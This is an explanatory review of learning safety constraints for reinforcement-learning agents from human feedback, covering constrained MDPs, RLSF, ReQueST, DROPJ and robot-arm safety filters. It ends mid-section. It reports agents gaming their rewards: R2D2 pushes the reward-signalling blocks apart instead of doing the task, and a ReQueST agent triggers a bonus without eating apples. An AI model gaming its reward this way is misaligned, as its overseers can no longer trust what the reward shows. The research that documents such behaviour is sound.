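# Learning safety constraints from human feedback, and whether it works beyond small test tasks

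## How an agent can learn a safety constraint from people

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a program that steers a robot or plays a game, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on what the agent may do while pursuing it. An engineer can sometimes write the limit as a formula, such as a top speed, but often nobody has one. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) uses self-driving as an example. A reward based on travel time is easy to write, but a formula for safety would have to cover aggressive lane changes, risky overtaking and the movements of everyone else on the road, and people disagree about what counts as unsafe. The agent can instead learn the limit from people, who might stop it, mark stretches of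 its behaviour as safe or unsafe, or pick the safer of two recordings.

Most demonstrations of this idea use small agents in grid worlds, simple games or simulated robots. A method that keeps a small agent safe through human feedback may or may not do the same for a larger one, such as an agent that steers by camera images or writes text. Researchers draw opposite conclusions from the existing evidence. Weighing it requires knowing exactly what the small agent learned and in what way the other agent is larger.

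### Reward, cost and budget

The usual mathematical frame is the constrained Markov decision process. At each time step the agent observes a state $s$ and chooses an action $a$; the rule by which it chooses is its policy, written $\pi$. The step brings a reward $r(s,a)$ and, on a separate account, a cost $c(s,a)$, a number that measures how unsafe the step was. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on $s$ and $a$. A full record of the states and actions from one run is a trajectory, and a contiguous piece of it is a segment. The agent's problem, as Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, set it out, is

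$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d.$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over the runs that the policy produces, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The budget $d$ is the largest expected total cost that a policy may incur. Because the limit applies to an average, a policy can satisfy it and still occasionally produce a run with a very high cost. If costs cannot be negative, a budget of zero rules out unsafe steps altogether.

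A delivery robot, for example, might have two routes. The short route has a reward of 10 and a safety cost of 1, because it crosses a busy yard. The long route has a reward of 6 and no safety cost. The robot's expected cost must stay within a budget of 0.2. If it takes the short route with probability $p$, its expected reward is $10p+6(1-p)=6+4p$ and its expected cost is $p$. Reward grows with $p$, so the best policy takes the short route 20% of the time, the most the budget allows, and has an expected reward of 6.8.

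### Putting a price on cost

Real problems have far too many policies to solve this way. The common device is a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda\ge 0$, which works as a price on cost:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\; J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big).$$

While $\lambda$ stays fixed, the agent faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which each step pays $r-\lambda c$, so a standard algorithm can handle it. Between rounds of training the price moves. *SafeDiSTL* (2026), a paper on teams of agents, gives the usual update, in which $\eta$ is a step size:

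$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\big).$$

The multiplier rises when the policy exceeds the constraint limit and falls when the policy stays below it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls the multiplier "a learned price of constraint violation".

In the route example, the short route is worth $10-\lambda$ after subtracting the penalty $\lambda$, and the long route is worth 6. The robot should take the short route when the penalty is below 4 and the long route when it is above 4. At exactly 4, the two tie. If the penalty starts at zero and the step size is 1, each short trip raises it by 0.8 (the cost of 1 minus the budget of 0.2), so five short trips bring it to 4. One more short trip raises it to 4.8. The long route is then worth more, and each long trip lowers the penalty by 0.2, so after four long trips it is back at 4 and the cycle repeats.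 In this cycle, one trip in five is short, which meets the budget exactly.

No single value of the multiplier produced the 20% policy. If the multiplier is fixed just above 4, the robot always takes the long route, and if it is fixed just below 4, the robot always takes the short one. The right mixture came from the multiplier moving back and forth. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) showed in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that this problem is not limited to the robot example. In their example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as it can in a third place, and no fixed weighting of the three rewards can guarantee that it learns to do so. They proved that if the multiplier keeps changing while the agent operates, then under standard assumptions the agent meets its requirements in the long run and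 earns close to the best possible reward. They also warned that stopping the process at an arbitrary moment does not yield a policy that can be trusted.

Papers disagree on this. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) states that the method converges to the optimal policy given unlimited data, citing a theorem from *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019). But that theorem shows only that the best reward under the constraint equals the value of the penalized problem at the best penalty weight. In the route example, both are 6.8. At a penalty weight of 4, either route gives 6.8 once the unspent or overspent budget is included. Knowing that value doesn't give the robot the 20% policy, so Calvo-Fullana and colleagues have the stronger argument.

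The swinging also causes trouble in practice, because a multiplier that reacts too slowly lets the policy exceed the cost limit for a long time before it catches up. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists the instability as a widely recognised problem, even with a single multiplier. One remedy adds terms that respond to how far the cost currently exceeds the limit and how fast that excess is changing. An agent can therefore break a constraint even when it has the full formula, so a failed experiment with human feedback doesn't by itself show that the labels were bad. A fair test needs a second agent trained by the same method on the true cost, meaning the cost that defines safety in the experiment.

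### When the cost is an estimate

An agent that learns its constraint from people has no access to the true cost. It uses a learned cost, which is an estimate from a model fitted to their feedback. Suppose the model estimates the cost of the short route as 0.5 instead of 1. The robot keeps its expected learned cost, $0.5p$, within the budget of 0.2, so it takes the short route 40% of the time. Its true expected cost is then 0.4, double the budget.

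The multiplier cannot correct this error. It settles around 8 instead of 4 and holds the learned cost exactly on budget. The reward curve would not reveal the error either, because the robot now earns 7.6, which looks better than the safe policy's 6.8. If the learned cost is too high, at 2, the robot takes the short route 10% of the time and earns 6.4, so it is safe but more cautious than necessary.

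The model that estimated 0.5 was right to rank the short route as the more dangerous of the two, but its estimate of the amount was wrong. That error matters because a budget limits the amount.

### What people can tell the agent

The most direct way to give feedback is to intervene. An overseer (anyone who gives the agent safety feedback) watches the agent act and blocks actions that look dangerous, as Saunders and colleagues did with Atari games in 2017. In related schemes, the overseer ends the run or takes the controls and steers the agent back to safety. The record of these interventions becomes training data. These methods require the overseer to keep up with the agent, which may have to act in real time, so Chirra and colleagues argue for collecting feedback between rounds of training instead.

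It is less demanding for the overseer to label behavior afterwards, marking each state or segment of a recording as safe or unsafe. In Chirra and colleagues' method, the overseer first sees the whole trajectory and then labels each segment, marking it unsafe if it contains even one unsafe state. They chose this coarse rule because they expected people to apply it consistently. Longer segments require fewer labels, but an "unsafe" label on a segment of a thousand steps doesn't identify which steps were unsafe.

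Training on segment labels can also be numerically unstable, because the probability that a segment is safe is the product of the probabilities for its states. If each of a thousand states is 99% likely to be safe, the product is about 0.00004. Chirra and colleagues avoid this problem by giving every state the label of the segment it came from and training the model on those labels, even where they conflict. Their rule assigns a cost of 1 to any state that appears more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. Some harmless states also get a cost of 1 because they tend to occur near dangerous ones. Under the strong conditions that the labels are correct and cover every state, the rule's only error is to mark safe states as unsafe, so a policy within budget on the learned cost is also within budget on the true cost.

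In a comparison the overseer sees two trajectories and says which is safer. Deep reinforcement learning from comparisons goes back to Christiano and colleagues in 2017, who used it to learn rewards. To turn such answers into numbers, researchers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one item. For costs, Li and colleagues write it as

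$$P(\tau_1\text{ preferred to }\tau_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat C(\tau_2)-\hat C(\tau_1))}},$$

where $\hat C(\tau)$ is the learned cost of trajectory $\tau$. Fitting the model means choosing the costs under which the overseer's actual answers are most probable. If the two routes have learned costs of 1 and 0, the formula has people choosing the long route as safer 73% of the time; at 0.5 and 0 the figure drops to 62%. Only the difference enters. Add 3 to both costs and every prediction stays the same, so comparisons on their own do not reveal which side of the budget a trajectory falls on.

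Safe/unsafe labels supply that missing reference point, and Li and colleagues model them with the same formula. They treat a "safe" label as a judgment that the trajectory $\tau$ has a lower cost than an imaginary trajectory whose cost equals the budget. They set the imaginary trajectory's learned cost to zero, so the probability that $\tau$ is safe becomes $1/(1+e^{\hat C(\tau)})$.

A reward sketch requires more from the overseer, who watches a recording and draws a curve showing how well the agent is doing at each moment. The curve dips where the agent does something dangerous. One sketch contains as much detail as hundreds of labels. However, the overseer has to give numerical judgments, and Chirra and colleagues cite earlier findings that people answer less consistently with numbers than with yes or no.

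Some methods combine different forms of feedback. In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) use comparisons to judge how well the agent did its task and safe/unsafe labels to judge how it behaved. They train the policy directly on both, without learning a cost first, because they argue that errors in separately fitted reward and cost models accumulate over long tasks.

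### The training loop

More often, training uses a cost model and runs in a loop. In Chirra and colleagues' version, the agent first runs its current policy to collect trajectories, and the overseer labels some of them. The cost model then trains on all the labels so far and assigns costs to the new trajectories. Finally, the algorithm updates the policy and the multiplier using the rewards and the learned costs.

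The loop has to repeat because a better policy reaches states that the old one never did, and the cost model has no labels for them. This is an example of distribution shift, in which a model meets situations that differ from those it was trained on. Chirra and colleagues therefore send the overseer only trajectories with enough states unlike any labelled before, so the overseer receives fewer of them as the agent runs out of new states to reach.

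Repeated rounds of feedback correct underestimates of cost much better than overestimates. If the model underestimates the cost of a region, the agent goes there, the overseer objects, and the estimate rises. The agent stays away from regions whose cost the model overestimates, so it never gets the labels that would correct the error. Chirra and colleagues suggest this is one reason their agents became overcautious when the system was allowed to discard old feedback.

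### Safety Gymnasium

Much of the evidence comes from *Safety-Gymnasium*, a family of simulated tasks that Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built at Peking University as a successor to OpenAI's 2019 Safety Gym. A simulated robot moves around a small arena under simple physics. The simplest robot, Point, can drive forwards or backwards and turn. Car has two driven wheels, and Ant and Doggo walk on four legs, which makes them much harder to control.

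In the Goal task, the robot must reach a marked spot, and then a new spot appears. In Push, it must push a box to the spot, and in Button, it must touch whichever of several buttons is lit. Circle rewards the robot for going round a circle that lies partly beyond a boundary it must not cross. Velocity tasks reward running fast but set a speed limit. The robot incurs a cost when it enters a hazard zone, touches a pillar or fragile vase, bumps into a moving object called a gremlin, crosses the boundary or speeds. Each unsafe step typically adds 1 to the cost. The robot usually receives a list of sensor readings, but some versions supply camera images.

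These tasks are not easy even when the agent is given the true cost. Ji and colleagues tested PPO-Lagrangian, which adds the multiplier to PPO, a widely used training algorithm, with a cost limit of 25 per run. On the easier version of Goal, the Point robot ended with a cost of about 38, compared with 48 under plain PPO, which ignores cost. Doggo incurred no cost on the same task, but it did so by getting hardly anything done. Its reward was 2, compared with 43 for the unconstrained robot. A cost figure can therefore be badly misleading when the reward is not reported with it.

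Li and colleagues tested learned costs in the simulator and found the same problem on Goal as in the route example, at a larger scale. With a budget of 20, an agent trained on the true cost finished at 20.7. An agent trained on an ordinary Bradley-Terry cost model finished at 27.0, about a third over budget, although its learned cost almost exactly matched the learned budget. On Button, the ordinary model's agent went over budget by about a quarter, while an agent using Li and colleagues' improved model stayed within it, even though the two models predicted labels about equally accurately (82% and 80%). They explain that one collision tends to lead to more, so true costs have a long tail of very bad runs, which the ordinary model compresses. Their improved model raises the learned cost of unsafe trajectories, and its agent finished at 18.5 on Goal. When they withheld the labels that the model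 normally receives during policy training, the agent's cost rose to 22.7.

Li and colleagues also ran the method of Chirra and colleagues on Goal, where the agent was too timid. It had a cost of 8.2 and a return of 5.8, compared with a return of 23.5 for the agent given the true cost. Chirra and colleagues had reported a return of 24.7 on Goal with the Point robot, close to what their own agents achieved with the true cost. Their cost budget was looser, at 40, but the more important difference is that they labelled every state individually. Li and colleagues attribute the poor result to feedback over long stretches, and an experiment by Chirra and colleagues with longer segments on Goal also suggests this.

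Labelling every state takes a lot of feedback. The Goal experiment used about 7,900 trajectories of 1,000 steps each, which required nearly eight million labels. These labels came from a program instead of people. The simulator computes the true cost from a formula, and a program can instantly turn that cost into labels or comparisons. Simulated feedback like this is standard in the field because it is easy to produce and repeatable, so many results on "human feedback" involve no humans.

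### Four meanings of "generalise"

A claim that one of these methods generalises may mean that it works with larger inputs, a different agent, a new task, or real people instead of a program. Success in one of these cases does not imply success in another, and the experiments above show why.

The most obvious way for a task to grow is to become high-dimensional, meaning that many variables describe its inputs or actions, as with images or text. The size of the input is a poor guide to how hard the constraint is to learn. In the tests of Li and colleagues, the walking robot Walker2d receives 12 numbers, Point on the Goal task 60, and the simulated Humanoid 350. The Humanoid's constraint concerns only its speed, while on Goal the model has to relate the robot's movements to the obstacles around it. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model exceeded the budget by about 18% on Humanoid and by 35% on Goal.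 If one simple feature of an image determined what was safe, success with images would be little evidence that a method can learn more complex constraints.

Chirra and colleagues learned a cost from one agent, Point, and used it without any new labels to train a different agent, Doggo, on the same task. On Goal, Doggo finished with a cost of 37, under the budget of 40, and a reward of 1.20. When trained with the true cost, it finished with a cost of 41 and a reward of 1.45. The transfer worked because they gave the cost model only the robot's sensor readings of its surroundings and left out its own speed and acceleration. That suits a constraint about obstacles, but a speed limit could not transfer this way because the model would have no data on speed.

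That experiment used the same task throughout. Moving a learned cost from Goal to Push would change the task and some of the obstacles. In the versions Li and colleagues used, both tasks have hazard zones, but Goal also has vases and Push has pillars. A cost model trained only on Goal would have no training labels for hitting a pillar. It might treat a pillar like a vase or like empty floor, and its score on Goal would not show which.

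Another question is whether these methods work with real people as well as with simulated feedback. Li and colleagues assume that feedback is consistent and free of noise, and Chirra and colleagues say that their method still needs trials with human subjects. Gong and colleagues ran such a trial. After testing their method with program-made labels on robot and driving tasks, they collected human comparisons and safety labels for two simulated driving tasks, an intersection and a U-turn. People judged 85% of the resulting behaviour safe, against 63% for a rival method that fits reward and cost models first. The sample was small, with ten trajectories per method for each of three training runs. Because people were the only source of labels, there was no true cost to score against, and both the training and the evaluation relied on human judgement. If the labellers and the judges made the same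 mistake, the 85% figure would not reflect it.

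## The case that these methods carry over to larger problems

Researchers who expect safety feedback to work on larger problems point out that people can recognise danger more easily than they can define it. A formula for danger has to cover more cases as the world gets more complicated, while the overseer's job of watching and objecting when something looks dangerous stays roughly the same. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, say they assume only that a person can recognise when a trajectory contains an unsafe state or is heading towards one.

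A safety cost learned separately from the reward might be reusable. A delivery robot must avoid hitting people whatever it is carrying. If it learns this as part of the reward for one delivery job, it has to learn it again for a new job, but a separate cost could transfer to a new job or even a new robot. Chirra and colleagues count this among the advantages of constrained Markov decision processes, and Safe RLHF, a training method for language models, relies on the same separation.

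An agent that learns by trial and error finds out that a cliff is dangerous by going over it, usually many times, which is harmless in a game but very dangerous on a mountain road. The proposed solution is to train a neural network on recordings to predict what the agent would see after each action. In this learned simulator, or world model, the agent can go over the cliff as often as needed while a person labels the result. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues pointed out in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) that the same simulator can also be used for later tasks in the same surroundings, so any accidents during the recording don't have to be repeated for each task.

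Different studies support different parts of this case. ReQueST, introduced by Reddy and colleagues, uses a learned simulator but includes safety in the reward instead of having a separate cost function. RLSF, from Chirra and colleagues, does learn a separate cost function, but in a hand-programmed simulator.

### How ReQueST works

ReQueST begins by training a simulator on recordings of an agent moving around. Reddy and colleagues had the agent act at random, so it could run into real hazards during recording. A program then uses the simulator to generate trajectories for a person to label. In some, several copies of the reward model disagree about the rating. Others are those the reward model rates highest, because the agent would later exploit any high rating mistakenly given to bad behaviour. The program also picks the lowest-rated trajectories, which supply examples of danger, and those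 least like anything the person has labelled so far.

To find each trajectory $\tau$, the program maximises

$$J(\tau)+\beta\log p(\tau),$$

where $J$ measures how well the trajectory serves one of these four purposes and $p$ is its probability under the simulator. A large $\beta$ keeps the trajectories realistic. With $\beta$ at zero, the program may invent scenes that could never happen.

The person labels every step as good, unsafe or neutral. Each label stands for a fixed reward, and the reward model is retrained on the labels. This repeats until the person is satisfied with the model's predictions, and the agent acts in the real environment only after that. It uses model predictive control, which means it tries many action sequences in the simulator, carries out the first part of the one with the highest predicted reward, and then plans again. The method treats an unsafe step as a step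 with a low reward and has no budget or multiplier, so a large enough reward can outweigh a danger.

Reddy and colleagues first tried ReQueST on a square map, where the state was the agent's two coordinates. The goal was in the lower left and a trap was in the upper right. The agent started in the lower left corner during training but in the upper right during the test, where it had to get round the trap. ReQueST learned to classify every unsafe state correctly, and its agent never entered the trap. Rival methods could get feedback only on places the agent had visited, so they never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

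The perfect safety record on the map is less impressive than it sounds, because Reddy and colleagues built that task so that asking about unvisited places would be decisive. They also set $\beta$ to zero, which let the program ask about any point, and a map with two coordinates has few places where a danger could be missed. In the video game Car Racing, where the agent sees an image made up of 12,288 numbers, the opposite setting worked best. It limited the program to showing trajectories that the simulator could produce, since people struggle to label an image that makes no sense. ReQueST beat the methods it was compared with there too, but the score was the true reward, which combines new road covered with a penalty for leaving the road, so it doesn't measure safety separately. Throughout, a program gave the feedback in place of a person.

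### Into three dimensions, with real people

Rahtz and colleagues tested whether the method would work in a 3D world with human labels. Their agent moves around an arena, which it sees in first person as a 96-by-72-pixel colour image. Two apples lie in the open, and a third is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. The agent "eats" an apple by getting close to it. In one version, the arena has no walls, so the agent can fall off the edge.

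Twenty contractors each spent eight hours exploring the arena, for a total of 160 person-hours. They were told to be thorough and not to fall. Rahtz and colleagues trained the simulator on the resulting 15,000 recordings. One contractor then spent eight hours drawing reward sketches for 500 short clips of random behaviour in the simulator. The researchers trained a reward model on these sketches and used a program to search for clips that the model rated very high or very low. One contractor drew sketches for 200 of those clips in another two hours, bringing the sketching total to 10 person-hours.

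Training the ReQueST agent involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than training R2D2, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learned from the true rewards. Even in its best case, R2D2 fell more than 900 times. The falls in ReQueST's training were all accidents by the contractors while they explored. When Rahtz and colleagues threw out every recording that contained a fall and collected new sketches, the final agent was about as safe as before. It had learned to avoid an edge that nobody in its training data had gone over.

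It was less capable than R2D2, though, eating two of the three apples on average while R2D2 ate all three. An agent that moved at random ate one and fell off in about half its runs.

Another version of the arena tested whether agents would tamper with their rewards. The environment signalled rewards through the distance between two red blocks, and touching a block counted as unsafe. R2D2 learned to push the blocks apart, which kept its reward high, and hardly did the task. ReQueST's agent did the task. Its rewards came from a model trained on the sketches, so moving the blocks would not have increased them. It still had more accidents than in the cliff version, which Rahtz and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of getting past the blocks in the smaller arenas.

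Performance stopped improving after about 250 sketches. This limits the cost of labelling, but it also means that more sketches would probably not have helped the agent collect the third apple. Rahtz and colleagues suspect that the simulator caused most of the agent's failures. Apples flickered in and out of view, and long predictions sometimes degraded into patches of colour. The simulator improved steadily with more recordings, but even a version trained on 100,000 of them still had these problems to some extent.

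### What the 3D result leans on

Rahtz and colleagues wanted to replace hand-written rewards, but they still used one. The sketches rose as the agent neared an apple, so an agent that followed only the sketches would walk up to an apple and stand there. They therefore added a bonus of 100, which the agent received when the predicted reward rose to at least 0.7 and then dropped to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, as happens when the agent eats an apple and the apple vanishes. The agent found that it could trigger the bonus without eating the apple, by repeatedly walking up to it, turning sharply away and looking back.

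The method also needed the detail that sketches provide. With the good, unsafe and neutral labels of the original ReQueST, the agent barely managed to eat one apple. Only about 10 of the first 500 clips showed the agent eating anything, so the labels contained almost no information about the task. The agent may still have learned from the labels what was dangerous, but it is hard to test whether an agent can do a task safely when it can't do the task.

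A more serious problem for the optimists' argument is that the contractors worked from written rules. They had to draw 2.5 for a distant apple, 5 for a close one and the lowest possible value as soon as the agent got too close to the edge. The researchers had already specified the danger, and the contractor applied that specification to blurry pictures. This was useful because a program could not easily have done it from pixels, but it doesn't test whether people can convey a danger that nobody knows how to define. Only one contractor sketched in each round, so the experiment also didn't test what happens when contractors disagree within a round.

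The claim of safe training also has a gap. A reward model's error on held-out sketches poorly predicted its agent's behavior, so Rahtz and colleagues ran agents in the actual game and kept the settings that worked best. They acknowledge that nobody could do this where accidents matter. Planning was also slow. With 50 machines in parallel, the agent took about 15 minutes to play an episode that takes a person 15 seconds.

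Some dangers have no visible approach. A robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor is safe until its grip opens, so a person can't mark a state as too close to danger, as they could if the robot were nearing an edge. Rahtz and colleagues suggest recording robots that drop plastic cups and hoping that the simulator carries over to porcelain. They conclude that ReQueST could plausibly solve safe exploration in general, at least where people supply the idea of what is safe. Their experiment supports the narrower claim that people can use camera images from a simulated 3D scene to steer an agent away from a danger that someone has defined for them.

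### Playing inside the simulator

In DROPJ, the method from *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026), a person replaces the program that searches for informative clips. The person plays the game inside the learned simulator for about five minutes, occasionally entering danger on purpose, and clips from that session become the questions. The paper compared DROPJ with ReQueST on Car Racing, using real users. ReQueST needed more than three minutes of computing for each 50-step clip, so the user whose feedback trained its safest model would have spent about four hours waiting.

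Playing saved time, but it didn't make the car safer. With the same kind of labels as ReQueST, the car scored somewhat higher, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance, and its time on the grass did not differ significantly. The car became safer when the question changed. The user first says whether each of two clips is safe and picks a favourite only if both are. The Bradley-Terry fit treats a choice made on safety grounds as certain, with a target of 1, and gives any other choice a target of 0.75. After 500 such answers, which took about an hour, the car spent significantly less time on the grass than it did after plain comparisons, but it scored lower because it slowed down for bends.

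DROPJ held up well with a poor simulator. When Kazantzidis and colleagues trained the simulator on 25 recordings instead of 600, it could barely draw a bend, but the car drove only a little worse. With 10 recordings, the car could hardly drive. They also changed the game after training. The car could handle a wider road, and a new colour for either the grass or the road, but it drove much worse when both colours changed. They thought the most likely explanation was that the reward model had learned to associate grey with road and green with grass. That rule is easy to learn from images, and success with it is weak evidence that the method would work for dangers that can't be recognised by colour. The car's good behaviour also broke down once more than about 15% of the answers about unsafe clips were wrong.

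### One label for a whole run

RLSF, which stands for Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback, reduces the amount of labelling by having the overseer mark whole segments. If $p_t$ is the model's estimate of the probability that the state at step $t$ is safe, the probability of an unsafe label is $1-\prod_t p_t$. Training on that expression becomes unstable for long segments, so Chirra and colleagues use a surrogate loss, a substitute that is easier to minimise. For each unsafe segment they make the replacement

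$$-\log\Big(1-\prod_t p_t\Big)\;\longrightarrow\;-\sum_t\log(1-p_t).$$

The substitute treats every state in an unsafe segment as unsafe. It is never smaller than the original loss, so pushing it down also puts a ceiling on the original. Minimising it amounts to counting. If a state turns up $n_g$ times in segments with a safe label and $n_b$ times in segments with an unsafe one, the best estimate of the probability that it is safe is

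$$p^*=\frac{n_g}{n_g+n_b},$$

and the state gets a cost of 1 when $p^*$ is below one half.

Suppose a harmless patch of floor beside a hazard appears in 30 safe segments and 50 unsafe ones. Its estimate is 0.375, so it wrongly gets a cost of 1. If the labels are right, an unsafe state can't be mistaken for a safe one, because every segment that contains it is unsafe. Its $n_g$ is therefore zero, which makes its estimate zero and its cost 1. A policy's learned cost thus equals its true cost plus an extra cost for the time it spends in safe states misclassified as unsafe. This extra cost is never negative, so a policy that keeps to the budget on the learned cost also keeps to it on the true cost.

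This kind of error is convenient for a safety method, but the proof needs correct labels that cover every state. If an overseer misses a hazard now and then, it does little harm, because most of the labels for that hazard are still right. But if the overseer never notices one kind of hazard, the method may give it a cost of zero, which underestimates the danger instead of overestimating it. Labels also can't cover every state in a continuous world, so a neural network has to fill the gaps, and the theorem doesn't cover how well it does so.

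Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF on 11 benchmark tasks. On seven, its agents came within roughly 80% of the best result with the true cost. On Walker2d, where a walking robot must obey a speed limit, the agent earned a reward of 2,783, against 2,947 with the true cost, and broke the limit on 0.05% of steps. The Circle task with the Point robot took only about 890 labels, one for each run. The task allowed no violations, but the agent crossed the boundary on 1.9% of steps, against 0.4% for the comparison agent.

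RLSF used one label per run on seven tasks, but on all seven the constraint concerns a single quantity, either the robot's position along one axis or its speed. On Goal and Push, where the robot has to avoid obstacles, Chirra and colleagues labelled every state, because the robot touches an obstacle so briefly that a label on a long segment gives little information about what went wrong. When they tried longer segments on Goal, the method overestimated costs considerably more than on Circle, and performance dropped. They also labelled every state in three highway-driving scenarios, because an untrained driver is so dangerous that every long segment would have been unsafe.

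The number of labels rose from about 890 on Circle to nearly eight million on Goal, even though the robot and the family of simulated tasks were the same. The only changes were a somewhat more complicated constraint and a task to match. The results were still uneven. On Push, the Point robot scored 2.7, compared with 6.0 for the best agent that the same algorithm trained on the true cost. All the feedback was simulated, without the mistakes that people make.

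RLSF saves the overseer some work by requesting labels only for unfamiliar runs. It converts each state to a short string of binary digits, so that similar states share a string, and selects runs with enough strings that are absent from the labelled data. In one comparison, this produced about 1,950 queries and better agents than 2,000 queries chosen at random or by the model's uncertainty. The tests used low-dimensional readings such as speed and distance. With camera images, new wallpaper might make a familiar room count as unfamiliar, and the overseer would then have to label runs that are new only in appearance.

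Chirra and colleagues also tried to correct the method's excess caution by raising the budget for the Car robot on Circle. The agent performed better, but the guarantee holds only if the increase is no larger than the overestimate of cost, which nobody knows in advance.

### Handing a cost to another robot

The transfer from Point to the four-legged Doggo is the most direct test of the reuse argument. Chirra and colleagues froze the cost they had learned with Point and used it to train Doggo from scratch. On Circle, Doggo earned a reward of 2.00 with the learned cost and crossed the boundary on 0.18% of steps. With the true cost, it earned 2.69 and crossed on 0.63%. The pattern on Goal was the same, with slightly fewer violations and slightly less reward under the learned cost.

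Doggo, a robot whose body and movements differ from Point's, got usable safety information without new labels. This is real but limited evidence that the methods carry over. Doggo earned only about a twentieth of Point's reward on Goal, whichever cost function it used. A robot that gets so little done may never reach many of the situations in which the transferred cost function would be wrong. Each average also comes from only three training runs.

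The transfer also required Chirra and colleagues to exclude the robot's own speed and acceleration from the cost model by hand. To do this, they had to know beforehand that safety depended on the surroundings, not on how fast the robot was moving. The optimists' argument starts from people's ability to recognise danger without analysing it, but this transfer depended on such an analysis.

### Real robot arms

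Rahtz and colleagues left open how their method would perform in the real world. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) tried a related method on a Franka arm, a common research robot. The arm had to handle an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The researchers collected 1,300 recordings: 1,000 of the arm moving at random, 150 of it picking up the bag safely, and 150 of it spilling sweets on the table. They then hand-labelled the images that showed a failure.

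Recognising sweets on a table is about as easy as oversight gets. By then it is too late, of course, and this is where the learned simulator helps. For each state $z$, an algorithm approximates

$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\;\max_a V(z')\Big\},$$

where $\ell(z)$ is negative if the image shows a failure and $z'$ is the state that the simulator predicts after action $a$. The value $V$ is negative if something has already gone wrong or if every available action leads to failure, so it marks the point of no return. In a simulated test with toppling blocks, a model trained on the labels detected a failure at step 28, once the blocks had fallen. $V$ was already negative at step 14, as they began to tip. The person labels the accident, and the computer works back to the moment when it became unavoidable.

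The arm follows its usual policy while $V$ is well above zero, and otherwise a safety policy takes over. Nakamura and colleagues deliberately trained a clumsy policy that lifts the bag by its closed end. It spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs on its own and in 4 of 15 with the safety filter, and three of those four runs lost a single Skittle. The filter did not interfere with a competent policy. In a simulated block-lifting task, the filter cut the accident rate from 36% to 20%. A rival filter based on a constrained Markov decision process either cut the rate only to 28%, or cut it to 22% but left 70% of the attempts unfinished.

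The filter still worked when the bag was a new colour or the table had a black cloth on it, but it failed with M&Ms, which come in a stiffer bag. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image encoder could match the new bags to the old one, but that the simulator had not been trained on bags that move that way. They also note that the simulator needs some examples of accidents before it can predict them. Collecting examples of 150 car crashes would be much harder than spilling sweets 150 times in a laboratory.

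Changing what counts as unsafe normally means recomputing $V$. *AnySafe* (2025) describes a filter that takes the constraint as an input instead. A Franka arm sweeps small objects around a table with a brush, and the user shows it an image of where the objects must not end up. This makes the filter more flexible to reuse than a fixed cost. However, the training labels again came from a calculation, based on the objects' pixel positions, rather than from human judgement.

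*SafeDojo* (2026) is the system closest to the constrained framework, as it has both a separate learned cost and a Lagrange multiplier. It trains a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, inside a learned video simulator. One network estimates task progress from the predicted frames, and another estimates the probability that the arm touches an obstacle. On a simulated benchmark, SafeDojo's rate of finishing the task without a collision was 8.25 percentage points higher than the best competing method's. When obstacles were in positions not used in training, SafeDojo only roughly matched the strongest competing method that used no learned simulator. On five tasks with a real Franka arm, it had the highest average rate of safe success.

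The data behind that last result are encouraging because the robot learned something about real collisions without causing any for training. All the collision examples came from simulation, and adapting the system to the real arm took 50 collision-free demonstrations per task. However, people did not supply the collision labels, so *SafeDojo* is evidence for learned simulators and separate costs, but not for learning from human feedback.

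All of these systems depend on the simulator predicting danger correctly. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes how safety estimates become too optimistic outside the training data, so that a filter misses unfamiliar failures and even some familiar ones. In one example, a simulated car has to avoid two regions, but the recordings never show it entering one of them. *When World Models Lie* (2026) partly addresses this problem by comparing the simulator's predictions with what the robot then observes and adjusting the safety estimate accordingly, which can activate the safety policy earlier. This reduced failures in a simulated manipulation task, including after changes that the simulator had not been trained for. However, the method had many failures to learn from, since 1,286 of its 3,000 training trajectories ended in failure.

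## The case that they fail as problems grow

Sceptics doubt that success in a small world predicts success in a large one. A grid world has a handful of dangers, and a clumsy agent runs into all of them within minutes. In a larger world, some dangers are so rare that a person might watch for months before seeing enough examples to train a classifier. Reinforcement learning also steers the policy towards any unsafe action that earns a high reward and that the learned cost has missed. Some sceptics make a separate argument, citing a proof that safe control is harder to generalise to new tasks than skill is.

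Much of the case goes back to one experiment on Atari games, whose authors concluded that their own method would not scale.

### Four and a half hours of blocking

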